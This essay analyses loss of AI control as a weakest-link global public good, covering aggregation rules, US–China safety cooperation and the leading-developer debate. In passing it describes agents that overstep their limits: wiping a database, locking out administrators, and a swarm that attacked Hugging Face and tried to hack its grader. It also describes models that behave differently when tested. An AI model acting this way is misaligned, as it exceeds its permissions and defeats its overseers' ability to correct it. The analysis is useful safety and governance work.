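# Loss of AI control as a weakest-link global public good

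## Loss of control, public goods and the ways separate efforts combine

In writing on artificial intelligence, loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Companies in a handful of countries build the most capable systems, but such a failure could hurt people anywhere. Some writers on AI governance therefore treat protection from an uncontrollable system as a global public good, like a stable climate, and argue that the least careful developer determines how well everyone is protected. If they are right, a government has a selfish reason to care how safely companies in a rival state work, and perhaps to pay for some of their safety measures. Others think that the leading developer matters most, or that the harm would fall mainly on the country that built the system. The disagreement is partly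 about AI and partly about an older problem in economics, which is how the separate efforts of many parties combine into a good that all of them share.

### Degrees of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the failure must be. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the term covers the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the International AI Safety Report, it covers systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that a coding agent that wipes a company's database against instructions arguably meets the first definition but not the second.

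They responded by sorting cases by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough for their cost to be estimated in dollars. They then placed the 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

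The lowest category on the scale is what Stix and colleagues call deviation, in which a system departs from what people wanted and does limited damage, and people stop it at little or no cost. Their examples include a shopping agent that bought an item when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They cap this category at about $1.4 billion in losses, which is a threshold the US government used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data counts as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. None of the 12 scenarios fell below that cap. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, and the definition at the head of this section also excludes it, as long as the people in charge can stop the system promptly.

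Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps with great sacrifice. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI system resists removal and recovery takes a long time. The other four scenarios, which all end in human extinction, are strict loss of control, where the harm is permanent and as severe as it can be.

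The sorting is rough. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the chart's two axes measure the same thing and cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a smaller one that lasts longer. They also warn that the boundaries between degrees are inexact and that a failure can cascade from one degree to the next.

Which countries have reason to worry about one another depends on where the harm from a loss of control would fall. Strict loss of control reaches every country by definition, even if it starts in only one, and Stix and colleagues infer that nations have a self-interest in making sure that others do not cause it. That inference seems sound given the definition, though how likely such an event is remains an open question. Bounded loss of control is defined by its total damage, so it might hurt one country, a few neighbours or nearly everyone. One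 of their illustrations is an AI system that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing, which in most cases could eventually be contained or at least confined to a region. But the bounded category also includes two engineered pandemics, which would cross borders.

### What the public good is

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Chin, 2021) gives a fireworks display as a local example and national defence as a national one. A global public good benefits people in all or nearly all countries. One of Chin's examples is the metric system, which anyone can use without depleting it. A good that meets only one of the two conditions is not a public good. Anyone can catch ocean fish, but a fish that one boat catches is gone for the rest. A satellite network can serve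 one more customer without loss to the others, but its owner can refuse that customer, so economists call it a club good.

Public goods tend to be in short supply because their providers cannot charge for them and everyone else can enjoy them without contributing. A national government can counter this free riding with taxes and regulation. Chin notes that international institutions often lack the legal authority to do the same.

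An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who acts. A person who gets vaccinated also protects the people around them, a benefit they may not consider when deciding. A developer that skips a month of safety testing gains a month and passes part of the added risk to people who had no say. Some externalities are local, such as noise from a workshop that disturbs one street. Preventing a harm is a global public good only if the harm would affect nearly every country. Calling the prevention of loss of control a global public good therefore assumes that the harm would spread that far.

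People mean different things when they call AI safety a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) lists seven candidates for the good, including controllable systems, shared scientific knowledge and effective governance. The dispute over careless developers requires separating three things.

- The absence of a catastrophe is a public good in the full sense if the catastrophe would have been global. A country that spent nothing on preventing it is exactly as safe from it as a country that spent billions, and neither uses up the other's safety.
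- Knowledge of safety methods passes only half the test. Ten laboratories can use a technique as easily as one, but its inventor can keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues observe that states may want to do so to hold on to a technological advantage, all the more because some safety research also makes systems more capable. They also expect such secrets to leak into general practice over time, so the shutting-out may not last.
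- One developer's safe system is largely that developer's own. The company can sell access, turn customers away, and collect the revenue that a reputation for reliability brings. What spills over to everyone else is a single benefit: the world has one fewer system that might escape.

Arguments in this area go wrong when they confuse these with one another. Protection from catastrophe can be a public good even though companies guard their safety techniques. Blomquist and colleagues note that the tools for supplying a good may be excludable even when the good is not. Safety work also need not always be short of funds just because the protection is public, since developers have commercial reasons to make their own products behave as intended. The claim about the least careful developer concerns the absence of a catastrophe.

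### Hirshleifer's island

An aggregation rule turns each party's separate effort into the total amount of the public good. Economists had long worked with a plain sum, and in 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer added two alternatives, as Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, recount. He introduced one of them with a story about a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each citizen owns a piece of the coast and decides how high a dike to build along it. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island. In the retelling in *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post with four landholders, it does Andy no good to have built a high dike if Carl has built a low one. (Whether self-interested islanders would build high dikes without being told to is a separate matter, on which Hirshleifer was more hopeful than later experiments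 have been.)

This is the weakest-link rule: the total equals the smallest single effort. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original article, wrote it as

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

where X is the amount of protection everyone gets and each x is one citizen's contribution. Under the summation rule the total is the sum of all the efforts, as when many factories cut their output of the same gas. Under the best-shot rule it is the largest single effort. Research can work this way: the team that tries hardest finds the cure, and everyone can then use it.

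Suppose three developers put in safety efforts of 2, 5 and 9. The rule for combining these efforts greatly affects the total, and it also determines which developer's next unit of effort is worth having.

| Rule | Total | Total if the developer at 2 adds one unit | Total if the developer at 5 adds one unit | Total if the developer at 9 adds one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
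| Summation | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Under the weakest-link rule, the most careful developer could cut its safety effort from 9 to 3 without making anyone less safe. The two least careful developers could stop their efforts altogether under the best-shot rule, and safety would again be unchanged.

The way efforts combine affects where an outsider should spend money. Suppose a government can pay for seven more units of effort and does not mind who does the work. If the weakest link decides, it should spend three units lifting the lowest developer from 2 to 5, then split the other four equally between the two lowest. The efforts become 7, 7 and 9, and protection rises from 2 to 7. If the best shot decides, all seven units should go to the developer already at 9, which raises protection to 16. Spending them on the lowest developer would not raise protection at all.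 If efforts simply add, the total is 23 wherever the money goes, so the government may as well spend it at home. The case for paying for a rival's safety work therefore depends heavily on how efforts combine, as well as on whether the payment produces the extra effort.

The numbers depend on a common unit of effort, and AI safety has no accepted one. The question of whose effort counts still applies to AI.

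### Between the extremes

Arce and Sandler say that the pure weakest-link and best-shot forms are uncommon among the problems that countries face together, and they propose milder versions. Under the weaker-link rule, small efforts count for more than large ones, but every effort adds something. Cornes and Hartley (2007) treat Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule as the extreme case of the weaker-link family. Arce and Sandler note that even on the island, the terrain may let a higher dike on one stretch do some good by itself.

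Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, models prevention so that a region that does more than the least careful one still gains from the extra effort, but each further increase adds less. Arce and Sandler give protection against computer viruses among networked users as another example, and they work through a numerical case with two countries. If one country contributes one unit and the other contributes nothing, the benefit to each, before costs, is 2. A second unit raises that benefit to 3 if it comes from the same country and to 4 if it comes from the other.

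Hirshleifer covered the whole range between the weakest link and the sum with a single formula, which orders the efforts from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. The total is the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. Weights that fall gradually give a weaker-link rule. For illustration, weights of 1, ½ and ¼ applied to efforts of 2, 5 and 9 give 6.75. One more unit of effort from the least careful developer then adds four times as much as one from the most careful. This is a strong reason to look at the least careful developers first, but unlike under the weakest-link rule, the others' efforts also count.

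Different parts of AI safety may also follow different rules. Blomquist and colleagues suggest best-shot for fundamental advances, such as methods for proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and weakest-link for basic safety capabilities and monitoring, which they would want wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. Both rules can apply at once. A single laboratory might discover a method that would make every system safer, but protection from catastrophe might not improve until the least careful developer adopted it.

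### Whether the water reaches everyone

All of this assumes that the whole island floods. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that Hirshleifer's example does not guarantee this, because a citizen could build a dike around his own plot. He imagines a square island split evenly between two people. Each has a coast two sides long, and a wall down the middle adds one more, so full self-protection costs half as much again as guarding the coast alone. That may well be worth paying if the neighbour builds nothing. Separate protection is wasteful if both people build it, because they end up with five side-lengths of dike between them when four would ring the island. But the lowest stretch no longer determines whether everyone floods, so the weakest-link rule holds only where nobody can wall himself off or where doing so costs too much.

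Some cases fall in between. *Flooding and the weak link game* describes a stream running through several properties, where a blockage caused by one owner's neglect floods the land upstream but not the land downstream.

For AI, the inner wall would be whatever lets a country keep out, or withstand, a system that escaped elsewhere. If such a wall is cheap, a careless developer abroad is mostly its own government's problem, but if no wall works, the developer is everyone's problem. How far the harm spreads is a separate question from how developers' efforts combine. An escaped system might threaten every country while the risks from several developers add up, so that care anywhere helps. Or the least careful developer might set the level of risk, but only for the people who live near it.

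## The view that the least careful developer sets everyone's risk

Those who worry most about careless developers abroad assume that no defence at home would work, or at least that none would work well enough. They usually make their case in a sentence or two before giving a recommendation. The full argument, pieced together from several of them, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers in more than one country will be able to build systems that could escape control and do great harm. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes two rival superpowers racing to build the most powerful systems first. He adds that leading scientists in neither country know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful.
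2. One escape is enough. Blomquist and colleagues write that "unsafe AI development in any location could generate risks for all".
3. The harm crosses borders. Chinese and Western scientists warned in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) that loss of human control "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". (IDAIS stands for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between the two groups.)
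4. Other states cannot fully shield themselves. Blomquist and colleagues observe that contagions cross borders whatever individual countries do, and they list catastrophic incidents from uncontrolled AI systems among the "borderless risks" that everyone faces.
5. So each state gains from care taken elsewhere. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, write that neither power benefits from a race in which "a model from either country could cause catastrophic harm anywhere".

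The first premise is the easiest to accept, since it requires only two capable countries. The second does not by itself show that the least careful developer sets everyone's risk. If one escape is enough, every developer's chance of failure matters, including that of the careful ones. The least careful developer comes close to setting everyone's risk only if it is much more likely to fail than all the others combined, which depends on how many others there are and how much their standards differ. The conclusion in step 5 holds either way, because a state benefits when developers abroad are more careful, even if the risks simply add up.

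Milder versions of the third premise do not require a worldwide catastrophe. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may find it hard to distinguish a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. A failure that did little physical damage abroad could still start a crisis there. A vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, writes in China Daily that accidents in one country could undermine confidence in the technology everywhere. Both risks give a state some reason to care about a rival's standards, though the commercial risk is a much weaker reason than the prospect of extinction.

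The fourth premise matters most, because a state with good enough defences of its own would have little to fear from a foreign failure. Yet the argument's advocates say the least about it. The IDAIS statement goes straight from the global nature of the risks to the need to treat safety as a global public good, without considering how well a prepared country might defend itself. It also recommends a contingency plan for severe AI incidents, which is a partial protection, and the better the plan worked, the less each country would have to fear from the others. Advocates could reply that the plan is itself a joint effort and would limit the damage without preventing it. The word "fully" in the premise matters because a state that could block nine-tenths of the harm would gain only a tenth as much from care abroad, and it might then find better uses for its money.

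The premises don't specify which country the least careful developer is in. Americans tend to apply the argument to China, but a Chinese official could apply it just as well to a company in California. A government might also find that the least careful developer is in its own country.

### Shanghai, Venice and Oxford

Three documents that appeared within nine months of each other brought the phrase "global public good" into this debate, but they did not all use it in the same sense.

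The earliest was a Chinese working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, by Wang, Jia, Zhao and colleagues, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. As Blomquist and colleagues describe it, the report treats safety as one part of governance, alongside reliability and fairness, and the good that countries share is the ability to govern AI. One country can learn from another's rules without using them up, as countries have done with nuclear and aviation safety. The report also stresses balanced development. This differs from the claim that the least careful developer sets everyone's risk, because a country that ignored the shared lessons would mainly miss out on their benefits.

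The Venice meeting in September 2024 brought the idea closer to loss of control. It was the third of the International Dialogues, and its host announced the participants in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). They included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao), along with governance scholars such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Their statement names loss of control first among the dangers, followed by malicious use. It asks states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their competition over capabilities, and makes three main proposals:

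- An international body would bring national safety authorities together and see that states adopt a minimum set of measures, such as registering models and agreeing in advance on warning signs that call for action.
- Developers would have to make a convincing quantitative case that a system is safe before deploying it, if its capabilities exceed a set threshold.
- Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research on safety and on ways to check what developers and other states say about their systems.

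The first proposal fits the weakest-link view best because it sets a minimum standard for everyone. To raise the lowest standard, IDAIS suggests incentives and penalties, such as making access to markets conditional on meeting global standards. Versions of the statement differ on how much research funding the participants wanted. The statement calls for funding that grows to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development, while the version Gardels reproduced in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, for the magazine *Noema*, has a target of a third. Gardels comes nearest to blaming the least careful developer, writing that money and security fears have put AI development in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious".

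Blomquist and colleagues published their paper in March 2025. The 16 authors came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutions. They list three approaches and discuss the weakest link in one short paragraph, where they call for basic safety and monitoring in every jurisdiction. They compare this with disease control, which needs surveillance everywhere because a disease can arise in one place and spread to others. They offer no model or data to support the claim that AI risk works the same way.

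The comparison supports the third premise better than it supports any particular policy. A new disease can emerge almost anywhere, and a poor country with few clinics may be slow to notice it, so paying for laboratories and trained staff there is an obvious remedy. Dangerous AI systems would come from far fewer places, and Blomquist and colleagues themselves say that most of the risk may originate in a handful of countries. The weak link in AI may therefore be a rich company in a powerful state that has the means to be careful but prefers to move faster, and money for monitoring would not change that preference.

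These documents are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Kai Jia and Jing Zhao appear to have co-written the Shanghai report, and they later co-wrote the Oxford paper with Sheehan and Singer. Bengio, who was in Venice, also co-wrote one of the main papers on sharing safety methods between rivals. Scientists and policy researchers from both countries can agree on the language, which is useful evidence about the prospects for talks, but the premises still need evidence of their own.

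### Reservations about responsibility and fairness

Blomquist and colleagues have doubts about their own framing, the first being that it dilutes accountability. People can now tell a leading AI company, or the government that oversees it, that safety is its job. That demand loses some of its force if safety becomes a good that all of humanity must provide. They would have countries start with local and national rules, which keep responsibilities clear, and build international rules on top of them. The weakest-link version is less open to this objection than general talk of public goods, because it focuses on a particular developer. It could still give other developers an excuse, since a company slightly more careful than its worst competitor can say that the problem lies elsewhere.

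The second worry is fairness to poorer states. Only a few countries build advanced AI, but a failure could affect every country, and so could the costs of new safety requirements. Blomquist and colleagues draw a parallel with climate negotiations, in which developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industry. Those negotiations produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but richer ones have more. They think poorer countries could have similar fears about AI, and that a promise of future abundance would not justify excluding them from decisions now. If applied carelessly, the weakest-link rule would add to the unfairness by requiring the most improvement from the countries with the fewest means, including some that will never host a developer capable of building a dangerous system.

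Both worries are about who should pay and who should decide, so neither is a reason to think the argument's premises are false. A careless developer could endanger everyone even if every proposed way of sharing the burden were unjust.

### How Chinese officials and scholars have put it

Chinese leaders have endorsed human control of AI in general terms. Premier Li Qiang called it a red line at Davos in January 2024, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter's review of that year. At the 2025 World AI Conference, he proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. *Special Edition*, the same newsletter's account of the conference, notes that safety and controllability stayed on the agenda of a ministerial meeting there but received little emphasis in the official summary.

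The term "public good" often has a different meaning in China. A Fudan University report discusses the country's work on "international public goods for artificial intelligence" as part of its cooperation with developing countries, so the good appears to be access to AI and the capacity to use it. A Chinese and an American official could both call AI a matter of global public goods when one means sharing technology and the other means preventing a catastrophe.

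Chinese scholars come closer to the argument from self-interest. Tsinghua CISS holds that cooperation on safety serves both countries, and a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote in Beijing Review (2026) that cooperation should be deepest where shared interests are greatest. But another commentary from Tsinghua CISS describes misuse by groups such as criminals and terrorists as the most promising starting point for the renewed US–China dialogue, and treats malfunctions of advanced systems as a separate category. Agreement on misuse would be useful, but it would not show that either government accepts the argument about loss of control.

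### From a shared problem to helping a rival

If the premises hold, they support the modest conclusion that a rival's carelessness puts one's own state at risk. Many writers go further and conclude that a state should help its rival to be more careful. Such help is called a safety transfer, and it consists of giving another state or its developers methods, tools, staff or money to make their AI systems safer.

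The favourite precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both sides wanted to prevent accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that America may again want to "keep its competitors safer to assure its own safety", provided it does not also advance China's AI. The precedent is encouraging, but it was an easy case because a lock does not make a warhead more powerful, whereas some AI safety methods improve the system they are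 meant to control.

Bucknall and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. If a state develops a technique that reliably makes a system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval, they think the state could share it, as long as doing so lowers global risk and reveals nothing sensitive. Sheehan would accept a small increase in adversaries' capabilities in exchange for safety. He imagines a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and says Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. There is no agreed way to measure either change.

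Knight and Singer propose sharing methods of looking for dangers while keeping the findings private. American and Chinese experts could discuss how to organise teams that attack a model's safeguards, or how to run laboratory studies of whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds, without revealing the tactics that worked. Knight and Singer also favour talks about external safeguards such as content filters, but they rule out any approach that requires access to a model's inner workings, because that access could reveal proprietary methods.

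This would leave out much of what matters for loss of control. Their main examples are people who use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid, and the figures they cite also concern misuse. US government research found that standard tricks for bypassing safeguards drew harmful responses from models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. These figures measure protection against misuse, not which system would be more likely to act against its developer's intentions. Finding that out, or fixing it, may well require the kind of access that Knight and Singer would put off limits.

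*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes almost the reverse. States would publish their alignment methods in full, including code and training procedures, and keep private whatever makes their systems more powerful. The post argues that a secret alignment method leaves rivals as dangerous as before, while a published one makes them safer without weakening its inventor's strategic position. The claim that the inventor loses nothing is too strong because, as the post acknowledges, training a model on human feedback improves both its alignment and its capability. The post proposes withholding the sensitive details of such methods or, where that is impossible, accepting a small strategic loss. That is reasonable, but it means that sharing can involve a trade like Sheehan's. The post also says that once others have the method they "also get safer", which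 assumes that they use it.

The case for safety transfer therefore needs at least four premises beyond those in the original argument:

6. The rival's developers are careless partly because they lack knowledge, staff or money, and would use these if they had them.
7. They would not respond by taking more risk elsewhere, for instance by building more powerful systems sooner.
8. Whatever the help adds to their capabilities, or reveals about the helper's, does less harm than the added safety does good.
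9. No other use of the same effort would lower the risk more.

The sixth premise has some support. Sheehan notes that technical research on the safety of the most advanced systems is newer in China than in America. Knight and Singer say that China lacks comparable infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks, partly because its regulators long concentrated on political content. But Sheehan also warns that safety work done as a half-hearted concession will fail, and says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want looser chip export controls in return. Help is of little use to a developer that already knows what to do and has decided against it. The seventh and eighth premises depend on how developers respond to help and on which method is shared, so a general argument about public goods cannot settle them.

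The ninth gets the least attention. Knight and Singer describe a case in which pressure seems to have brought about much of the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, and scientists around the world condemned him. China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. Many of its rules now resemble those in Europe and North America, at least on paper. International bodies encouraged the changes, but the essay does not describe any foreign payment for them. For AI, the alternatives to a safety transfer include the market-access conditions that IDAIS proposed, better defences at home, and stricter rules for a state's own developers. Stricter rules could be the best use of effort if the most dangerous systems are being built at home.

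## The view that the leading developer matters most

The argument for focusing on the leading developer rests on capability. An AI system that escapes control can cause grave harm only if it is capable enough both to escape and to do damage afterwards. The leading developer, meaning the one with the most capable systems, will build such a system first. People who take this view would therefore concentrate safety work on the developers with the most capable systems. Some add that a lead gives the leader time to be careful, or that a leader with trustworthy systems could protect everyone else from other developers' failures. One can accept the point about capability and still doubt that the leader will use its time well.

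Much of the recent writing in favor of this view comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He has a commercial interest in the idea that companies like his should stay ahead. He may be right, but that interest is a reason to look for independent evidence.

### Why a careless laggard may not yet be dangerous

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because that year's models could not act coherently in the world and had no significant ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. On this account, even a very careless developer in 2023 could not have lost control of a system in a way that mattered to another country.

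Amodei now favours slowing down, partly because of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with about the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In his comparison, greater capability alone raises the damage from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars.

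Amodei applies the same reasoning to legislation. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes compulsory outside testing for models that use more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover loss of control, cybersecurity, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. A developer whose models stayed below the threshold would be exempt, however careless it was.

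This is a good reason to test the most capable systems first, but being behind only delays the danger from other developers. The level of capability at which systems become dangerous does not rise when the leader passes it, so a careless developer seven months behind reaches it about seven months later. AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme of introductory courses, gives examples from the early 2020s of how quickly others catch up. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released a language model of comparable size, though it may not have performed as well. Within another half-year or so, roughly six developers had similarly large models, including some in South Korea and Israel.

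AI Safety Fundamentals also describes how many businesses could together cause a disaster by each deploying a moderately capable system that pursues the wrong goals. A rule that covers only the most capable models would miss this scenario. A threshold based on computing power has a related weakness, because as methods improve, a later developer may reach the same capability with less computing power and stay under the limit.

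Being in front also does not make a developer careful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one of the leading companies, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. As long as only a few leading companies have dangerous systems, those who worry about the leader and those who worry about the least careful developer should both want better practice at those companies. They disagree once a careless follower has equally dangerous systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives some support to those who worry about the least careful developer. He writes that where a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI, it matters enormously how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

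### What a lead buys

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument about time in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities rise very fast. He argued that keeping such systems under control might require a developer to stop for six months during this period, or to move a large share of its computing power from capabilities to alignment. A developer with a two-year lead could do that, but one with a two-month lead would have no margin, and fear of the other side would push it to race ahead.

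Aschenbrenner thought it unrealistic to expect a treaty to achieve the same result. He argued that any government that took the dangers of advanced AI seriously would also see the advantage of building it first, and that each side would fear the other was about to break the agreement. He concluded that a healthy lead for the democracies was the main hope, and perhaps the only one.

A lead helps in this way only if the leader is willing to use it, and each month of it can be used only once. How much of the lead it would need to use is disputed. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. He would have companies in democratic countries slow down together, so that none falls behind the others. But *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that he accepts that the size of the American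 lead limits how much they can slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would protect that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, guarding against model theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is far too little time. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, holds that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since no American lead is close to that long, he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement. He would have the United States resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and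 then as slowly as it could without losing.

Neither man can prove his figure, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. A lead may be enough if the remaining work takes a few months, but if it takes a decade, the leader will run out of time and how careful its followers are will matter a great deal.

### How long the lead is

*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones. If China kept its present pace, Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up nearly all of that lead, and Amodei's year or two would far exceed it.

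If American developers slowed down, though, Chinese developers might slow down too. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they can distil American models, copy efficiency gains that American laboratories have proven, and pick up ideas from blog posts, gossip and espionage. It estimates that without those advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as they are now. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese developers would have roughly six months less of new material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or on automated research would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

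These estimates also suggest that the leader's pace matters, largely regardless of how careful the leader is. If followers owe much of their speed to the leader, then a faster leader shortens the time until the least careful follower has a dangerous system.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that measuring the gap with China in months understates the American position. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China does. As AI systems do more of the research, that power lets the country run more automated researchers and more experiments at once, so it could slow down now and still move faster later. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong, including that export controls fail or that China pools its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. Pooling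 matters because the nine-to-one ratio compares countries, and no single American company has all of the American share.

Competition between American companies limits what any one of them can do. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic tried giving up some of its lead in November 2026. Amodei said the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of Amodei's essay, he called this "very substantial" in a field where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same account says he estimated that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The lower end of that range is close to ChinaTalk's estimate.

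The six-week delay is a large part of a lead of a few months, but only a very small part of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. It also did not slow his competitors. Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October. If one company holds back, its own next model is safer, but the field still reaches critical capabilities at about the same time unless the others hold back too.

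Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, further shorten the time a lead remains useful. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore in May 2026 to set priorities for safety research. They estimated that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model fairly easily. So a year after the leader reaches some capability, many people outside the few rival companies may be able to misuse or mishandle it.

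### The danger of racing for a lead

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the argument's usual assumption against it. They grant that the first country with superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, would gain a decisive military advantage. But if rival governments believed this too, they would have strong reason to steal the leader's work or use force to stop it. A rival might hold back from force if it thought it could still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety.

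They add that the same assumption makes the leader's own system the most dangerous one to lose control of. A system that could defeat every other military could also destroy the state that built it. Such an advantage would also probably require a very sudden jump in capability, which might make existing methods of control useless and would leave little time to develop new ones.

Katzke and Futerman's reply is strong against anyone who expects a sudden and decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner did. It is weaker against someone who wants a modest lead in a technology that improves gradually, and they distinguish a race to superintelligence from a general technological advantage. They reject racing as a way to create time for safety work, but their reply leaves intact the case for doing that work at the front of the field. If the leader's system is the worst one to lose control of, careful work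 is most valuable there.

### Whether a leader could protect everyone else

A careless follower would matter less if the leading developer could deal with any AI that escaped the follower's control. On Hirshleifer's island, this would be like one landowner building an offshore sea wall, so that flooding no longer depended on the low dikes on the beach. Everyone's level of protection would then depend on the strongest defender, which is close to the best-shot rule.

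Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would use AI to defend one another, sharing intelligence and providing enough AI-led cyberdefence for all members. The proposal is aimed more at hostile governments than at runaway AI systems, but some of the same tools would work against both. AI Safety Fundamentals suggests that the most dangerous period may be between when someone can build powerful AI and when someone can build it safely. After that, safe systems might make society more resilient, and developers might have less reason to deploy unsafe ones.

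The leader would have advantages in such a contest. A system that escaped from a follower would probably be months behind the leader's own, and the leader might have far more computing power for defence. Defensive tools are also improving. The Singapore participants reported that new models had raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. But an attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as it finds one, while a defender also has to get the repair installed everywhere. The participants listed faster patching, including in critical infrastructure, as a research priority, so defenders can't yet count on it.

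All of this assumes that somebody notices the failure in time. The same participants say that some of the most capable models can already tell when people are testing them and change their behaviour. A system that could hide its intentions until it had copied itself widely would be much harder to defend against. The defenders would also depend on AI systems to watch for it. Verifying that an AI overseer is trustworthy remains an open research problem, so a leader that had not solved alignment would be relying on overseers that were also unreliable.

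Even a quick and reliable defender might not stop every kind of harm. Amodei concedes in a footnote that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A good cyberdefence could shut an escaped system out of the power grid, but it could not recall a pathogen that the system had already helped to release. The leader could most plausibly protect others from failures that spread through software, leave visible traces and come from systems much less capable than its own.

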